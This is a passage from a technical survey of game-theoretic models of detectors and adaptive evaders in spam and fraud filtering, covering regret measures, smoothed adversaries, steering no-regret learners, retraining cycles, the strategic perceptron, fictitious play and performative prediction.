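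An operator who never switches catches 60% of items in every round. Switching brings one round at 100% and then at least one at zero, an average of at most 50%, so the operator must switch rarely to keep policy regret low. Ordinary regret compares each round with a surprise switch but leaves out the bad round that would follow, so an operator who never switches has ordinary regret of 0.4*T*. An operator who switches every second round has negative ordinary regret, but it catches only half the items and has policy regret of 0.1*T*.

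Arora, Dinitz and colleagues set the reward for staying at 50% instead of 60%. That leaves a loophole, because switching every second round earns as much as never switching and does well on both measures. Any reward strictly between 50% and 100% closes it.

They argue that such behaviour is unlikely in practice, because evaders want to get items through, not to maximise the operator's regret. The conflict disappears if both sides use low-regret algorithms that are also stable, meaning that changing the opponent's last few moves barely alters the mix the algorithm plays. Multiplicative weights is stable in this sense, and each side's policy regret is then at most its ordinary regret plus a term of order *m*√*T*. An evader that jumps to the other channel as soon as the detector moves isn't stable, so the theorem doesn't cover the fast reactions that cause the four-move cycle.

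### Forcing an error in every round

An adversary with enough control over the items can defeat even ordinary regret bounds. In the earlier example of thresholds on a spam score, coin-toss labels made any detector wrong half the time. An adversary who can predict the detector's answers can make it wrong every time.

Suppose items that score above some unknown threshold between 0 and 1 are malicious, and the first item scores 0.5. If the detector labels it malicious, the adversary makes it benign, which puts the threshold above 0.5, and sends an item at 0.75 next. If the detector labels it benign, the adversary makes it malicious and sends an item at 0.25 next. Each error halves the range where the threshold can lie, so the range is never empty. After *T* rounds the detector has made *T* errors, even though some threshold would have labeled every item correctly.

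Randomising reduces the expected errors to half but no further. The coin-tossing version doesn't even require an adaptive adversary. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) gives a sequence of scores that an adversary can fix in advance,

*sₜ* = 1/2 + ε₁/4 + ε₂/8 + … + εₜ₋₁/2ᵗ,

where each ε is +1 or −1 by coin toss. The label of item *t* depends only on εₜ, which the earlier items don't reveal. Adaptation therefore doubles the number of errors, but what makes thresholds impossible to learn here is the adversary's unlimited precision.

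Learning theorists use two measures of how rich a family of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the family can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, and any finite VC dimension is enough for learning from a stable source. The Littlestone dimension is the number of rounds for which an adversary can keep forcing errors as above while some classifier in the family has made no errors. This number is infinite for thresholds.

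### Evaders with limited precision

A smoothed adversary chooses a probability distribution, from which the item is drawn at random. The distribution is σ-smooth if its density is at most 1/σ times the uniform density everywhere. With σ = 0.01, for example, the adversary can't confine its items to less than a hundredth of the space.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) explain in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* why this restores learning in the threshold game. Once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than σ, the adversary can no longer be sure of placing a point inside it. With σ = 0.01, the chance of doing so is at most about one in ten after the range has been halved ten times, and one in ten thousand after twenty. *Online Learning* (2011) had already shown that even exponentially small noise makes thresholds learnable.

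Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend this to every family with finite VC dimension *d*, against adversaries that see all past items and detectors. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, they bound regret by

√(*Td* ln(*T*/(*d*σ))) + *d* ln(*T*/(*d*σ)).

The bound depends on the adversary's precision only through a logarithm. Over 3,650 rounds with thresholds, making the adversary 10,000 times as precise as one with σ = 0.01 raises the square-root term by only about 31%.

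The method replaces the infinite family of detectors with a finite set of stand-ins and runs multiplicative weights on that set. Each detector in the family has a stand-in that agrees with it on almost all of the space, but an adaptive evader could target the small regions where the best detector and its stand-in disagree.

To rule this out, Haghtalab and colleagues match the evader's items with random ones. Suppose the evader picks an item at random from a region that covers a fraction σ of the space. They draw *k* points uniformly from the whole space and, if any land in the region, use one of those as the evader's item. The item then has the same distribution as before. The probability that no point lands in the region is (1 − σ)^*k*. With σ = 0.01 and *k* = 1,500, the chance of this happening at least once in 3,650 rounds is about one in a thousand. The evader's items therefore almost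 certainly belong to a larger set of random points, few of which fall in the regions of disagreement.

An evader can be limited in ways other than smoothness. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) study which sets of distributions allow learning when the adversary can choose any distribution in the set. For linear classifiers, which label items by a weighted sum of their features, the same sets allow learning against adaptive and oblivious adversaries, though the rates may differ. For these classifiers, a single algorithm works for every learnable set and doesn't need the set as input. For some other simple families of classifiers, adaptive adversaries are strictly harder to learn against.

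How far this applies to real evaders depends on how finely they can control what the detector measures. A spammer who doesn't know the filter's exact score has limited precision in roughly the required sense, but one who can query the score and make tiny edits may not be limited in this way. The bounds also concern ordinary regret, so they don't establish whether evaders would have produced easier items in response to another detector.

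### Steering a detector that learns

An evader who knows that the detector keeps its regret low can use this knowledge to plan its strategy. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a low-regret learner and an optimizer that tries to maximize its own total payoff. Here, the detector is the learner and the evader is the optimizer. The paper's benchmark is then the evader's Stackelberg value *V*, what it would earn per round by committing to a mixed strategy to which the detector best responds.

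If none of the detector's options is redundant, the evader can always get very close to *V* per round by playing its Stackelberg mix, adjusted slightly so that the detector has a unique best response. To avoid high regret, the detector must play that response in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

In a zero-sum or constant-sum game, the evader can't do better than the value of the game in the long run. Whatever it gains the detector loses, and low regret limits the detector's average loss to that value. With false alarms or evasion costs, the evader's gains no longer match the detector's losses, because each hurts one side without helping the other.

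Deng and colleagues show how an evader can exploit the difference. The table below shows their abstract game, with filter names for the options and one small payoff set to 0.1. The evader's payoff is listed first.

| | Old filter | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | (0, 0.1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Attack | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The strict filter stops the attack but causes false alarms when the evader sends decoys. If the evader commits to attacking more than half the time, the detector's best response is the strict filter, and the evader gets −2. If the evader commits to attacking half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, so *V* = 0.

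Now suppose the operator always deploys the filter with the best total record, and the evader sends decoys for 500 rounds and then attacks for 500. During the decoys, the old filter's record rises to +50 while the strict filter's falls to −500. The old filter loses its lead within 50 rounds of attacks. The operator then switches to the lenient filter, whose record is 0, because the strict filter takes all 500 attack rounds to recover. The evader earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall. The operator's total payoff is 0, and no single filter would have done better against the same moves, so the operator's regret is zero.

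The same plan works against multiplicative weights and other methods that rarely use a candidate whose record is much worse than the best one's. The evader only needs to track the candidates' records, which determine what the detector will do next.

Costs alone don't guarantee that steering helps the evader. Deng and colleagues prove that the evader can't beat *V* if the detector has only two options. In the two-channel game with a cost of 0.5 on channel B, the evader's Stackelberg value is 0.25 per round, the same as its equilibrium payoff, so it gains nothing by steering.

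An operator with more options can protect itself by keeping swap regret low. Swap regret measures how much more the operator would have earned by replacing each candidate, in the rounds when it was used, with the best alternative for those rounds. In the example, the strict filter would have earned 450 more in the rounds when the operator used the lenient one, so swap regret is high even though ordinary regret is zero. Against a detector with low swap regret, the evader can't get more than *V* per round in the long run. Blum and Mansour showed how to convert any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

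Finding the best way to steer a learner is hard in general. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) treats it as a computational problem and notes that earlier solutions relied on the special structure of particular games. But an evader can gain without the best plan, and the plan described above takes almost no computation. To use it, the evader must know the operator's payoffs and roughly how the detector learns. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the optimizer knows only its own payoffs and receives advice about the learner's algorithm. This is closer to the position of a spammer who has probed a filter but doesn't know how its operator weighs false alarms.

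## Models in which each side answers the other's last move

An operator who retrains fully, and only on the newest evasions, plays a best response to the evaders' last move. If evaders respond to each new detector in the same way, the two sides are playing alternating best response, the rule that produces the four-move cycle in the two-channel game. Real detectors use hundreds or thousands of features rather than two channels, so it isn't obvious that they would cycle too.

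Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study adversarial training, in which a designer attacks the current model, retrains it on the attacked data and repeats. They prove that this process can fail to converge, even for simple linear classifiers. The same equations describe an operator who retrains a detector only on the most recent evasions.

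### How retraining reverses a feature

In their model, each item has a label *y*, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Feature *i* has mean μᵢ among malicious items and −μᵢ among benign ones, and the features are independent once the label is known. The detector adds up the features with weights *w* and labels an item malicious if the total is positive. Training minimises

average of max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·*x*) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖².

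The first part penalises items on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small.

The adversary can shift every feature by up to ε. For every malicious item, the most damaging shift lowers each feature with a positive weight by ε and raises each feature with a negative weight by ε. Balcan and colleagues call a feature robust if its mean is larger than ε in absolute value, and non-robust otherwise.

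Suppose ε is 0.5 and a feature with mean 0.2 among malicious items has a positive weight. Evaders lower that mean to −0.3. In the new training data a low value is a sign of malice, so the retrained weight is negative. Evaders now do better by raising the feature's mean from its original 0.2 to 0.7, and the next retrained weight is positive again. The weight of a feature with mean 1 keeps its sign, because evaders can't push the mean below 0.5. The general theorem is that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is zero or negative, and if the weight is negative, the next is zero or positive.

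These reversals can ruin the detector. Suppose malicious items have two features with mean 0.2 and one with mean 1. If we ignore random variation and λ is large enough, the retrained weights are proportional to the shifted means.

| Detector's weights, up to scale | Evaders' reply | Score of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, −0.3, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.17 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.3, −0.3, 0.5 | −0.17 |

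The reply in each row becomes the training data for the detector in the other row. In every round, all the malicious items score below zero and get through, although a detector that used only the third feature would catch them all.

The model is harsher than spam filtering in one respect, because its adversary also shifts benign items, while spammers don't alter other people's mail. If benign items are left unchanged, the weights in this example still flip, but only because the budget is more than twice the weak features' mean. The strong feature then outweighs the two weak ones, and the detector catches everything. By the same arithmetic, evaders would need eleven weak features to get through in every round.

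### Why the flipping doesn't die out

The sign theorem alone doesn't rule out convergence, because a weight could change sign forever while shrinking to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove non-convergence for data with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability *p*, and many weak ones. The budget must exceed twice the mean of each weak feature, and both the number of weak features and λ must be large enough. For example, if *p* is 0.7 and the weak features have variance 1, their condition requires λ to be above about 5.6, however many weak features there are. Under these conditions, the weak features keep at least a minimum share of the weight, so the detector changes by at least a fixed amount each round.

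The game nevertheless has an equilibrium without randomisation. Evaders shift the strong features by the full budget but move each weak feature only as far as zero, where it no longer distinguishes malicious from benign items. The retrained detector gives the weak features zero weight, and evaders then gain nothing from any other shift. Every equilibrium has the same detector, which gives zero weight to all the non-robust features.

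Plain retraining doesn't reach this detector, and would move away from it even if it started there. If evaders don't alter the features that the detector doesn't use, a weak feature returns to its natural mean of 0.2. The next retraining gives that feature a positive weight, and the flipping starts again.

The operator can reach the equilibrium detector by acting as a Stackelberg leader and anticipating the evaders' reply. It replaces *x* in the training loss with the item evaders would send against *w*, then minimises the resulting loss. The operator has to know ε to do this.

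Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features of mean 0.01, a budget of 0.02 and a strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating retraining classified all unaltered items correctly and none of the attacked ones. The anticipating method scored 70% on both.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and varied the number of gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights) they took between attacks. With one step, the two methods did about equally well under attack. Further steps fit the detector more closely to the newest evasions but lowered the accuracy of alternating retraining, by about 10 points with two steps and almost 20 with three.

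### A perceptron that never stops making mistakes

Cycling can occur even without full retraining. A perceptron is a linear classifier that changes its weights only after a mistake, by adding or subtracting the item it got wrong. If some line through the origin separates the two classes with a margin, an ordinary perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, show that this guarantee fails when senders react.

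In their model, an item passes if its score is zero or more, and every sender, honest or not, will move an item up to a distance α to make it pass. Suppose α is 0.5 and there are two malicious items, A at (−1, 0) and C at (−0.5, −1), and one benign item, B at (0, −1).

1. The perceptron starts with zero weights and lets A through. It subtracts A, which gives weights (1, 0).
2. B passes, correctly. The sender of C moves it to (0, −1), exactly where B is, and it passes too. The perceptron subtracts (0, −1), which gives (1, 1).
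3. B is now 0.71 from the boundary, too far to move, and the perceptron wrongly blocks it. Adding B restores the weights (1, 0).

If B and C keep arriving in turn, steps 2 and 3 repeat forever. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would work perfectly, because B would be 0.45 from the boundary and could reach it, while A and C would be 0.89 away and could not. These weights happen to be the average of the two settings the perceptron alternates between.

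Ahmadi and colleagues fix the algorithm with two changes. First, an item passes only if it lies at least α beyond the old boundary, so a sender can reach the new threshold only if the unaltered item would have scored zero or more. Second, when a malicious item lies exactly at the new threshold, where altered items stop, the algorithm shifts it back by the full α before using it in an update. The algorithm can't tell how far the sender moved the item, but assuming the maximum ensures that the update still goes in a useful direction.

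The repaired perceptron makes at most ((*R* + α)/γ)² mistakes, where *R* is the largest distance of any unaltered item from the origin and γ is the margin of the best separator. For the three items above, this bound is 44, compared with 21 for an ordinary perceptron on unaltered items. The repaired perceptron actually makes only one mistake, on A. After that, the sender of B can just reach the raised threshold and the sender of C can't, so both items are classified correctly.

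However, B's sender has to alter the item every time. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that the repaired perceptron can cause infinitely many such alterations. One of their algorithms stores a corrected version of every past item and finds the separator with the widest margin for all of them. They bound the number of mistakes it makes and the number of alterations, assuming the operator knows the cost of altering an item.

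These results also assume perfectly separable data. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) allows a small fraction of inconsistent labels but assumes that items are spread uniformly over a ball. Its algorithm requests labels only for items it has blocked, which are unaltered because evaders have no reason to alter an item that will be blocked anyway. An operator using this method would have to review blocked mail, since user complaints mostly concern delivered mail.

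### Keeping the old evasions

The detectors in the flipping example failed because each was trained on only one kind of evasion, without the earlier examples of the opposite kind. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, analyse a loop that keeps all its training data. The loop trains a detector, works out how evaders would alter each malicious training item to get past it, adds any altered versions that are new, and retrains on everything. It stops when a pass produces no new evasion.

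In the three-feature example, with λ again large enough, the loop soon ends. A detector trained on the original items, at (0.2, 0.2, 1), has positive weights, and evaders reply with (−0.3, −0.3, 0.5). Training on both gives weights proportional to their sum, (−0.1, −0.1, 1.5), and evaders reply with (0.7, 0.7, 0.5). Training on all three gives (0.6, 0.6, 2). The evaders' best reply is again (−0.3, −0.3, 0.5), which is already in the training set. It scores 0.64, so the detector catches it. Unlike at equilibrium, the weak features still have some weight, but too little for evaders to escape detection.

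The guarantee follows from the stopping rule. When the loop stops, the training set contains the best evasion of every malicious training item against the final detector, so the training loss includes the loss from those evasions. The detector's loss under attack therefore can't be higher than its training loss. Li and colleagues note that the argument fails if the operator removes old evasions or reduces their weight to restore the balance between malicious and benign items.

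The retraining loop must stop if the number of possible evasions is finite, and in the experiments it took between 5 and 20 passes. On Enron emails with 30 features, it did nearly as well as a method that directly minimises the loss under attack, but that method doesn't scale to many more features.

As in any simulated race, the guarantee depends on the quality of the simulated evaders, and finding the best evasion is computationally hard for many detectors. Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to an approximate search that starts from many random points, but the bound holds only with high probability and includes an allowance for missed evasions. The bound also covers only the malicious items in the training set, so it does not apply to a new kind of scam.

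Even with perfect simulation, the loop stops when it finds no *new* evasion, though old ones may still work. In the two-channel game, it stops as soon as the training data includes both channels. The final detector checks one channel, so evaders use the other and every item gets through. The guarantee still holds, but only because the training loss is equally high. More data can't help because no single detector handles both evasions.

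### Fictitious play and its speed

In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each side replies to the other's full record of moves. An operator who trains on all past evasions does this, but real evaders reply to the detector they face, which is usually the newest. Robinson's theorem that each side's average play converges therefore doesn't cover this case.

The theorem would apply if the operator checked each item with a detector drawn at random from all its past ones, because the evaders' best response to that mixture is the move they would make in fictitious play. Both sides must also have finitely many moves.

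Convergence can be very slow. Researchers measure it by the gap, the total the two sides could gain if each played a best response to the other's average. For a game with *m* moves on one side and *n* on the other, Robinson's proof implies that the gap after *t* rounds is at most of order *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)). With 20 moves each, dividing that bound by ten takes 10³⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was *t*^(−1/2) in every game, which would require only 100 times as many.

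*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved Karlin's conjecture for players who may break ties in whatever way slows convergence most. Its game extends the two-channel game to *n* channels, and the gap shrinks only as *t*^(−1/*n*). The same game converges at Karlin's rate under a fixed tie-breaking rule, so the conjecture could still have held for fixed rules. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) ruled this out with a ten-move game that has no ties after the first round and converges at a rate of *t*^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed games that converge even more slowly.

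| Moves per side | Gap after *t* rounds | Increase in rounds to cut the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | *t*^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 11 | *t*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 20 | *t*^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 76 | *t*^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

These games were specially constructed, and nothing suggests that spam filtering resembles them. Still, an operator can't assume that convergence will be reasonably fast just because the game is finite. Multiplicative weights doesn't have such slow cases, because its regret bound holds in every finite game.

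Even when the averages converge quickly, the players repeat the same move for longer and longer runs, as in matching pennies. Wang shows that in rock-paper-scissors the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. After 10,000 rounds the gap is only about 0.013, but the next run lasts 201 rounds.

### Double oracle

Fictitious play weights past moves by how often they occurred. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, instead keeps a list of detectors and a list of evasions, and weights them by finding the equilibrium mix of the game restricted to those lists. Each side then adds to its list the best response to the other's mix, chosen from all possible moves. The process stops when neither side can improve on its current mix, so the two mixes are an equilibrium of the full game.

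In the two-channel game, suppose both lists start with only channel A. Evaders add B because the detector is watching A. In the new restricted game, evaders always use B, so the detector adds B too. Both lists now contain both channels, the equilibrium is an even mix of the two, and the process stops.

In a finite game the process must reach this point, because every pass before the last adds at least one new move. In the worst case the lists grow to include every move, but the process often stops far earlier. An operator could run the process on real evasions, because the operator can test every archived detector on every stored item. But the operator would have to deploy the calculated mix on each pass, and real evaders may not send their best response.

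### When one fixed detector can't be an equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues found an equilibrium with a single fixed detector, while the two-channel game has none unless evasion carries a large penalty. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) traces the difference to whether evaders are penalized for needless changes. In its model, evaders can move each item a limited distance and incur a small penalty, either for each item moved or for the distance. The paper proves that this game has no equilibrium with a fixed detector.

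The reason is easiest to see when only malicious items move. Evaders alter an item only if this gets it past the detector, so they move malicious items across the boundary from a strip just inside it. The strip then contains only benign items, and a retrained detector would label it benign. The original detector is therefore not the best response to the attack it provokes.

Without the penalty, evaders may also make changes that achieve nothing, and an equilibrium can depend on those changes. In the model of Balcan and colleagues, evaders have to keep shifting weak features that the detector ignores. If those shifts carried even a small penalty, evaders would stop making them, the features would become informative again, and the detector would start to use them. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) likewise proves that an approximate equilibrium with a fixed detector exists when evaders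 face only a distance limit, and contrasts this with the result for penalised evaders. Most real evasion takes some effort, so the model with a penalty is probably closer to practice.

Pinot and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that an attack designed to work against any detector is strictly less effective than one tailored to the detector in use. Evaders are therefore less effective whenever they have to act before probing the latest detector.

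Randomising between detectors helps the operator in this setting. Pinot and colleagues start with any detector, find the best attack on it, and train a second detector on the attacked items. They prove that choosing between the two at random, with a large enough share for the first, has a strictly lower worst-case loss than using the first alone. They prove no minimum size for the improvement, so it may be tiny. In their illustration, attacks succeed on 8 items against the original detector, on 7 after ordinary adversarial training, and on 6.5 on average against an even mix. They also describe how to extend the mixture by repeatedly training a new detector on attacks against the current mix.

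*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the adversary needs to randomise too. Half of the items are at 0 and belong to one class. The rest belong to the other class, split evenly between −1 and 1, and the adversary can move any item by up to 1. The operator has two classifiers. One assigns only points below −1/2 to the second class, and the other only points above 1/2. Under attack, either classifier alone gets everything wrong, while choosing between them at random with equal probability gets three quarters wrong on average. If the adversary always moved the items at 0 in the same direction, the operator could switch to the classifier that still gets those items right, and only half of all items would be misclassified. The adversary prevents this by tossing a coin to choose the direction for each item at 0.

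The example depends on the limited choice of classifiers. A rule that assigned every item to the first class would get only half of them wrong, although it would be useless as a detector. Meunier and colleagues also prove a general theorem that doesn't depend on this limited choice. It shows that approximate equilibria exist for any family of classifiers that meets some mild technical conditions, once both sides can randomise.

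*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* shows that, in a model where the defender is unsure what the attacker wants, an optimal defence only needs to randomise over a family of threshold classifiers.

An operator with several old detectors can average their scores, which gives a single predictable answer for each item, or pick one detector at random for each item. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that the error rate under attack never exceeds that of the worst detector in the set when the operator picks at random, but it can when the operator averages. The paper constructs two linear classifiers whose average does worse under attack than either of them.

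## Models in which the detector shapes its own training data

The models so far specify how evaders choose their reply, but performative prediction leaves that rule open. When an operator deploys a detector with parameters θ (for instance, its list of weights), evaders react, and the operator then sees items from a distribution D(θ). The theory describes this reaction only by how strongly D(θ) changes with θ. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework for all predictions that influence what they predict, and lists fraud detection as one case.

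Full retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the detector with the lowest average loss on D(θ). A stable detector satisfies G(θ) = θ, so retraining on the data it induces returns the same detector.

In the basic model, the environment reacts to each detector as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. An operator who deploys the same detector in March and again in June should therefore see the same mix of items both times. The model excludes evaders who remember earlier detectors, as well as seasonal scams and other changes unrelated to the detector.

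### Three quantities and their ratio

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the detector changes. D is ε-sensitive if the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε‖θ − θ′‖. This is the average distance that items must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For example, suppose evaders want to lower a linear score but incur a penalty of *s*²/(2ε) for moving an item a distance *s*. Their best reply shifts the item's features from *x* to *x* − εθ, so the sensitivity is exactly ε. A smaller penalty for the same alteration means a larger ε.

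The smoothness β limits how much the loss gradient, which tells training how to adjust the parameters, can change when an item moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. Adding the usual penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss guarantees a γ of at least λ. The three combine into one ratio,

ρ = εβ/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable detector from any starting point.

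### Why retraining converges when ρ is below 1

The proof compares what happens after two different detectors, θ and φ. Let *v* = G(φ) − G(θ) be the difference between their replacements.

1. On the data that φ provokes, G(φ) is the best detector, so the average gradient there is zero (leaving aside limits on the parameters).
2. On the data that θ provokes, the best detector is G(θ), at a distance ‖*v*‖ from G(φ). By strong convexity, the average gradient at G(φ) is now at least γ‖*v*‖.
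3. The gradient changed only because the data did. The data moved by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, which can change the average gradient by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Hence γ‖*v*‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, or

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

If ρ is below 1, retraining any two detectors brings them closer together. Retraining leaves a stable detector unchanged, so two stable detectors would stay the same distance apart. There can therefore be at most one, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it exists. After *k* rounds, the deployed detector's distance from the stable one is at most ρ^*k* times the starting distance. Cutting that distance a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds if ρ = 0.5, 66 if ρ = 0.9 and 688 if ρ = 0.99.

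Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is *y*θ, and the response is *y* = εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ. Whenever θ is positive, *y* is positive, and the retrained detector jumps to −1. Then *y* is negative, and the next detector jumps to 1. The detector alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

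The assumptions also explain why heavy regularisation didn't stop the flipping in Balcan and colleagues' model. Evaders in that model shift a feature by their full budget as soon as its weight changes sign, so a tiny change in the detector can cause a large change in the data. No finite ε bounds the ratio of the second change to the first.

### A linear response

Suppose a detector assigns a score θ to all messages that match some pattern. The operator trains with squared loss, so the retrained score is the share of matching messages that were malicious. If the score is 0, evaders flood the pattern and that share is practically 1. As the score rises, evaders leave and the share falls to 1 − *b*θ. Retraining then follows the rule

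θ_next = 1 − *b*θ,

for which ρ = *b*. Starting from a score of 0, the rule gives the following sequences.

| Strength of reaction | Successive scores | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688, … | settles at 2/3 |
| *b* = 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | alternates forever |
| *b* = 1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, 3.438, … | diverges |

The stable score is 1/(1 + *b*), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by −*b*. With *b* = 1.5, the stable score is 0.4, but each retraining overshoots it by more than the last. Scores and shares must stay between 0 and 1, so in practice this detector would swing between those two extremes. A detector that keeps cycling may therefore still have a stable setting that retraining never reaches.

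Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky to a logistic regression model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed when ε was large. A version of retraining that updated the model by one small step per round also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the theorem's condition for that method. The conditions can therefore be stricter than necessary. The simulated applicants followed the shift rule *x* − εθ exactly, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real people react.

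### Damping the reaction

An operator can lower ρ by penalising large scores. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a general version of the linear rule in which the retrained score is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the detector plus a multiple of the deployed score. In the example above, the stable signal is 1 and the multiple is −*b*. Adding a penalty δθ² to the squared loss divides the retrained score by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever *b* is less than 1 + δ.

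With *b* = 1.5 and δ = 1, the rule becomes θ_next = 0.5 − 0.75θ and settles at about 0.29, below the stable score of 0.4 without the penalty. If evaders react equally strongly to every pattern, the penalty shrinks all the scores in the same proportion, and the detector still ranks the patterns correctly. If their reactions vary in strength, the ranking can change. For example, a pattern with a weaker signal of 0.8 that evaders never adjust would settle at 0.4, above the 0.29 of the pattern with the stronger signal.

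Hardt also shows how to find the stable score without waiting for convergence. Starting from 0, the penalised rule gives 0.5 and then 0.125. The second change is −0.75 times the first, so *b* = 0.75 × (1 + δ) = 1.5, and the unpenalised stable score is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Two retrainings are enough, but only if the response is linear and doesn't drift in the meantime.

The reaction is also weaker when only part of the traffic adapts. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a share α of the data comes from a source that ignores the detector. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable detector by (1 − α)ρ, instead of by ρ as it would if all the traffic adapted. With ρ = 1.5 and α = 0.4, the factor is 0.9, so retraining converges.

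This matters for filters because most senders of legitimate mail don't react to the filter. Suppose ρ would be 5 if all traffic were reactive. If only 10% of traffic is reactive, the factor is 0.5. But operators often give malicious items more weight in training because they are rare. If an operator reweights the data so that half of it is malicious, the factor rises to 2.5 and the guarantee no longer applies.

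The unreactive traffic can change for its own reasons, though, which moves the stable detector. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss from tracking the stable detector by a multiple of the starting distance plus the total distance it moves. When α is constant, the multiple is proportional to 1/(1 − (1 − α)ρ), so it is five times as large when (1 − α)ρ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Retraining on the newest data therefore works well if the outside changes are slow but badly if they are fast and erratic.

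### When evaders switch abruptly

Evaders often care only whether an item gets through, so they are unlikely to respond gradually. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the score θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. For a filter that blocks at scores of 1/2 and above, this means that evaders use a pattern while the filter delivers it and abandon it as soon as the filter blocks it.

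No score θ is stable. If θ is below 1/2, every matching message is malicious and the best score is 1. If θ is 1/2 or more, every matching message is benign and the best score is 0. If the detector is retrained on the newest data each round, its score therefore alternates between 0 and 1. The score is always the opposite of the correct label, so the squared loss is 1 in every round.

If the detector instead trains on all past data, as in fictitious play, its score is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the score goes to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. It approaches 1/2, and the loss approaches 1/4. No fixed score would have a loss below 1/4 once evaders had reacted to it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use this example to show that averaging over the past can steady a feedback loop that has no stable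 point.

The better scores do not improve the blocking, however. When the score is 1/2, the filter blocks the pattern while only benign senders are using it. When the score is 3/7, the filter delivers the pattern and evaders use it again. Every decision is still wrong, as it was when the score jumped between 0 and 1. No other score would help, because evaders use the pattern precisely when the filter delivers it. The operator would need a feature that separates malicious from benign messages within the pattern.

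### Why a stable detector can be hard to find

A stable detector exists for any finite ρ if evaders respond gradually, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters are bounded. When ρ is above 1, however, retraining may not find it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable detector is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. This makes the problem as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

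The hard cases that Anagnostides and colleagues construct look simple. With loss ½‖θ − *z*‖², the retrained detector is the average item *z*, or the closest point to it that the limits on the parameters allow. The response sets *z* to θ plus small nudges. In a stable detector, every nudge is either zero or pushes against one of the limits. They choose the nudges so that finding such a detector solves a problem already known to be hard. Because *z* nearly copies θ, the sensitivity is barely above 1. The response is also linear, so the difficulty comes from the limits. Without them, the operator could find a stable detector by solving a system of linear equations.

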